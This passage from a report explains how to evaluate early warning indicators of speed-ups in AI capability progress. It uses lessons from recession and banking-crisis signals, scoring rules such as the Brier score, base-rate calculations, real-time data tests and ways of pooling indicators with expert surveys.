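| More than 50% of indicators | 83% | 15% | 43% |
| More than 80% of indicators | 26% | 3% | 54% |

Which threshold is better depends on the purpose. A government deciding on a costly measure might want the threshold whose warnings are right 61% of the time, while one deciding whether to start cheap preparations might prefer the threshold that misses fewer recessions.

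A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014), from the Bank for International Settlements, traces the name to the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up the trade-off in one number, the chance that a random reading from before a shift is higher than a random reading from a quiet period. A useless indicator has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

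Suppose a composite of early signals stood at 2.0 and 0.8 just before two shifts, and at 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 in five quiet quarters. A threshold of 1.8 gives a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.7 gives a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 40%. If each reading before a shift is paired with each quiet-quarter reading, the one before the shift is higher in eight of the ten pairs, so the AUC is 0.8. If the second shift had followed a reading of 1.6 instead of 0.8, the AUC would be 1, so with only two shifts, a single reading can make a mediocre indicator look flawless.

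BIS's *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) has a real example with only two events, the British banking crises of 1991 and 2007. Its indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, is above its long-run trend. A threshold of 9 catches both crises, with some false alarms. With a threshold above 11.5, the indicator misses the 2007 crisis and the hit rate drops to 50%, because with two crises it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A method tested on the two recent speed-ups in AI would have the same three possible hit rates, and even if it caught both, the 95% interval for its true hit rate would extend down to 16%.

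The value of lead time depends on the decision the warning is meant to inform. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) argues that indicators should be judged by how well they meet policymakers' needs, including the need for timely and stable signals. If a safeguard takes six months to prepare, an alarm two months before the experts react counts as a hit but comes too late. An alarm that switches on and off is also hard to act on, so a test should count reversals as well as hits.

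### Scoring probabilities

A method that gives a probability instead of an alarm tells users more but needs a different kind of score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

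*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the best-known rule for scoring probability forecasts, to provide an agreed way to grade weather forecasts. In its usual form, the Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes a shift has a 30% chance and reports 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% raises that to 0.25.

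Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between p and x would reward dishonesty. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting zero. A panel that thought a shift unlikely would therefore minimize its expected penalty by reporting zero.

The invented example below covers four quarters, with a shift in the third.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
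|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator's probability of a shift | 10% | 20% | 60% | 30% | |
| Indicator's score | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| Score for always answering 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.210 |

The indicator has a much better average score than the constant answer, but only because of quarter 3. If there had been no shift, the indicator's average would have been 0.125, compared with 0.010 for the constant answer. When shifts are rare, the Brier score depends mostly on a few quarters.

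Forecasts of the capability index itself provide more to score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces a strictly proper rule for numerical forecasts to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. This rule, the continuous ranked probability score, applies the Brier score to the forecast probability that the result will fall below each possible value, then adds up the scores. If someone forecasts an index of 150 with a standard error of 4, and the result is 156, the score is about 4.0 points. With the same central forecast and a standard error of 1, it would be a worse 5.4, because the forecaster was too confident.

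### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues' detection method had an average false alarm rate of 38% in simulations. Suppose a method with that rate catches 90% of shifts, and a shift has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period. In 1,000 such periods, 100 would contain a shift, and the method would detect 90 of them. It would also raise 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods, so 90 of its 432 alarms, or 21%, would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest false alarm rates in the simulations.

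| False alarm rate | Chance of a shift after an alarm | Chance of a shift without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

An alarm at the average rate only doubles the chance of a shift, whereas the absence of an alarm cuts it to less than a fifth. Such a method would therefore be more informative when it raises no alarm. But this depends on the assumed 90% hit rate. If the method caught only 60% of shifts, the chance of a shift would still be 7% without an alarm. Ho and colleagues report detection times for their simulations, not hit rates, and their method narrowly missed the 2024 speed-up in real data.

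If missing a shift would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule in the first section justifies acting when the chance of a shift exceeds 20%. An alarm from the average method barely justifies acting, and an alarm from the worst method doesn't.

The 10% starting chance of a shift matters even more than the false alarm rate. Two speed-ups in 16 quarters suggest a rate of about 12% a quarter, but the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 38%. Across that range of starting chances, the chance of a shift after an alarm with a 38% false alarm rate runs from 4% to 60%. The starting chance and the false alarm rate must also refer to the same length of time. The 38% false alarm rate is the share of whole simulated histories with a false alarm, so it can't be applied directly to a single quarter.

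A second alarm adds less evidence when both methods tend to make the same errors. If each method has a 90% hit rate and a 38% false alarm rate, one alarm raises the chance of a shift from 10% to 21%. A second alarm raises it to 38% if the methods' errors are independent. But if both methods use the same benchmarks, whatever causes a false alarm in one will often cause a false alarm in the other. If the second method also raises an alarm after 80% of the first method's false alarms and 95% of its correct ones, the second alarm raises the chance only from 21% to 24%.

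Disagreement between two such methods is more informative. If the first raises an alarm and the second does not, the chance of a shift falls to about 6%, lower than before either method was run. An analyst who reports only the alarms and omits the related methods that found nothing would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

### Testing on the data of the day

A revision can turn apparent growth into a decline. In May 2026, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Inched Up in April* (2026) reported that its index of current US economic activity rose 0.3% in April. Two months later, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in June* (2026) reported that the same index fell 0.1% in April. Economists call each published version of a series a *vintage*, and a real-time test uses only the vintage available on each forecast date.

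Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, ran one of the first tests of the US leading index on real-time data. The index's forecasts were substantially worse than tests on revised data had suggested. As Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) summarize the result in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, the index helped considerably in forecasting industrial production on revised data, but this advantage disappeared on real-time data, where a simple model based only on past production often did best.

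Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's compilers had chosen its components to fit the past. The Conference Board disputed this. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, found that the index improved real-time forecasts of a broader measure of activity, even with the components in force at each date. They attribute most component changes to better or discontinued data, but acknowledge that the list adopted in 1996 removed two false signals from the index's history, which would make its record look better than the one users had experienced.

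Heij and colleagues then found almost the reverse of both earlier results. For 1989 to 2009, the index reduced the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10–15%, which makes the typical error 5–8% smaller. It didn't improve forecasts of the broader measure. The conflicting results suggest that the leading index has some value, but how much depends on the period and the measure being forecast. Every method Heij and colleagues tried did considerably better on revised data, so testing on revised data would overstate how accurate these methods are in real time.

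A real-time test for AI needs archived copies of the capability index and a rule for which published score counts as the result. Heij and colleagues gave their methods early data but compared the forecasts with the latest revision of the data, which is the best estimate of what happened. A capability index changes more radically than an economic series because its publisher can add benchmarks or replace the statistical model. It would therefore be safer to specify the result in advance, for example as the score published one year after the target date, converted to the original scale.

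### Recession warnings without a recession

A forecaster who uses real-time data can still be wrong when an old relationship stops holding. US short-term interest rates rose above long-term ones in July or October 2022, depending on the measure, but no recession followed. According to NBC Los Angeles, this pattern, called an inverted yield curve, had preceded every recession since the mid-1960s and had given only one false alarm.

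Other signals failed in the same period. Fortune (2024) quotes the economist Ryan Boyle as saying that basic recession signals had "really failed us" for two years. One was the rule that two consecutive quarters of falling output mean a recession. Output appeared to fall in the first two quarters of 2022, but employment and spending suggested otherwise, and a later revision turned one of the declines into growth.

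The leading index had also pointed to a recession. The Conference Board withdrew that signal in February 2024 because six of the index's ten components had strengthened over the previous six months (*About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index*, 2024). The rule in that release required a six-month fall of 4.4%, while the release described earlier with composite indexes used 4.2%. The difference is small, but a threshold that can change makes it harder to say afterwards which warnings the rule gave.

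An analyst who treated these signals as independent confirmation of each other would have become more confident in the wrong forecast. The yield curve also had a record covering more than half a century, whereas no signal of AI progress has been tested on more than a few shifts. Its reputation depended partly on whether people counted episodes or months. It had been wrong about only one episode, but by Kelley's monthly count, an inverted curve identified only 57% of recession months a year ahead. A test of AI signals should therefore specify whether an alarm that lasts five months counts once or five times.

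### Pooling an indicator with a survey

Experts in the 2020 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered statistical methods more promising than judgment for forecasting AI, but thought judgment could usefully supplement them. The simplest way to combine the two is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error.

Suppose a survey implies that a capability index will rise by 9 points a year, with a standard error of 3, and an indicator implies 15, with a standard error of 4. The precisions are 1/9 and 1/16, so the survey gets 64% of the weight and the indicator 36%. The pooled estimate is 0.64 × 9 + 0.36 × 15, or about 11.2 points a year, with a standard error of 2.4. If experts based their answers partly on the same indicator, the two errors would be correlated and pooling would help less. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weights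 would give 10.4 points a year and a standard error of 2.9.

The method assumes that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but expert forecasts of AI capability have recently been too low more often than too high. If the survey is 4 points too low because experts haven't registered a shift, the pooled estimate is about 2.6 points too low, which is more than its stated standard error. Surveying more people increases this error because it gives the outdated survey more weight. If a larger sample cuts the survey's standard error to 1, the survey's weight rises to 94% and the pooled estimate drops to 9.4.

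One remedy is to include possible bias in the survey's error. If the survey could easily be wrong by 4 points in addition to its random error of 3, its total error is 5 and the pooled estimate rises to 12.7. This is better than adding 4 points to every survey, because experts may correct their mistake, and a fixed adjustment would then make the forecast too high.

Averaging also fails when the truth is either the old pace or the new one. Suppose the old pace is 8 points a year, a shift would have raised it to 16, and nothing in between is plausible. The pooled figure of 11.2 is then certain to be wrong. The analyst needs the probability of each pace, and that depends on how the survey would behave after a shift:

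- If experts respond to a shift immediately, their answer of 9 is strong evidence for the old pace. Starting from even odds, the survey and the indicator together leave a 24% chance that the pace is 16.
- If experts would still answer 9 for several months after a shift, the survey is no evidence either way. The indicator alone raises the chance to 82%.

The data are the same in both cases. Almost everything depends on recognition lag, which a formula based on standard errors leaves out.

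### Asking experts before the reading arrives

Experts could state in advance what they would conclude from each possible reading. A survey might ask for the probability that the index will rise by more than 12 points next year, first without conditions, then supposing that the composite exceeds 2 next quarter, and then supposing that it doesn't. When the reading arrives, the organizers can use the matching answer instead of waiting for another round.

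These conditional forecasts can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an expert gives an event a 10% chance overall, but 40% after a high reading and 10% without one. If the expert also thinks a high reading has a 15% chance, the conditional answers imply an overall chance of 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 10%, or 14.5%, not 10%. To keep the other answers, the expert would have to lower the estimate without a high reading to just under 5%. Many people forget that if a high reading would raise their estimate, the lack of one should lower it.

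The answers also show how much experts trust the indicator. Raising the probability of fast growth from 10% to 40% is justified only if a high reading is six times as likely when fast growth is coming as when it isn't. The alarm with a 90% hit rate and a 38% false alarm rate is only 2.4 times as likely to go off when a shift is coming as when one isn't. An expert who would raise their forecast that far on such an alarm either has other reasons to trust it or would be overreacting.

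Experts may not follow their own conditional forecasts, because a hypothetical reading comes without the news that would accompany a real one. If the composite rose because one company had changed how it classified its research, experts would be right to ignore their earlier answers. Comparing those answers with the next survey would still be useful. If experts had said a high reading would raise their forecast to 40%, but it rose only to 15% when the reading came, the gap would be a direct measure of their hesitation, provided that nothing else important had happened.

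### A fair test

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experts ranked the validation of forecasts, including partly resolved ones, among the highest priorities in the field. A fair test of an early warning method could work as follows:

1. Before the test begins, the developers publish the signals, weights, alarm threshold and a definition of a shift. For example, a shift could mean that the index rises at least 50% faster over the next year than over the previous three.
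2. On a fixed date each quarter, they save the available data and publish the probability of a shift and a forecast of the index six months ahead, with a range.
3. On the same date, they record two rival forecasts. One extends a straight line through the frontier models to date. The other converts the latest published survey into the same units by a rule fixed in advance.
4. An outside group scores all three forecasts and publishes every result, including false alarms and withdrawn warnings.

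Extending a straight trend line can forecast well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Russell and Norvig, in a 1995 textbook, extended the trend in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human in 1997. A composite that is no more accurate than such a line adds complexity without improving the forecast. The composite must also be compared with the expert survey, because it could beat the line simply by repeating what experts already believe.

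The test should count the survey from its publication date, since outsiders couldn't use it earlier. A second comparison, using the date the experts responded, would show how much of any lead the early warning had was due to publication delay rather than to experts recognizing the change late. For example, if LEAP's panel recognized a shift in June and the results appeared in September, an alarm in July would come before the published results but after the panel had recognized the shift.

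Epoch AI's comparison of eight trend curves is a good template for the scoring. It calculated some errors by day as well as by release, so that periods with many new models would not dominate. The comparison relied on hindsight, and to avoid this in a new test, analysts must fix the method before they know the results. They could also choose the weights using data up to 2024 and test them on the speed-up of late 2025, but that gives only one trial, and anyone designing the method today already knows the outcome.

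Scoring alarms alone would take far too long to show whether a method works. Suppose a method has a true hit rate of 90% and a true false alarm rate of 38%, 10% of quarters contain a shift, and the method converts each alarm or silence into the correct probability of a shift. Its expected Brier score is 0.081, compared with 0.090 for always forecasting 10%. Scores vary so much between quarters that the expected advantage would take about 180 quarters, or 45 years, to reach twice its standard error. Cutting the false alarm rate to 14% would shorten the wait only to 30 years.

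Scoring the six-month forecasts of the index would show sooner whether the method beats the trend line. If the method's errors were on average one point smaller than the trend line's, and this advantage had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across forecasts, nine separate half-years would be enough to detect it. That would still take four and a half years. Issuing forecasts every month would shorten the wait only slightly, because forecasts for overlapping periods are affected by most of the same unexpected events.
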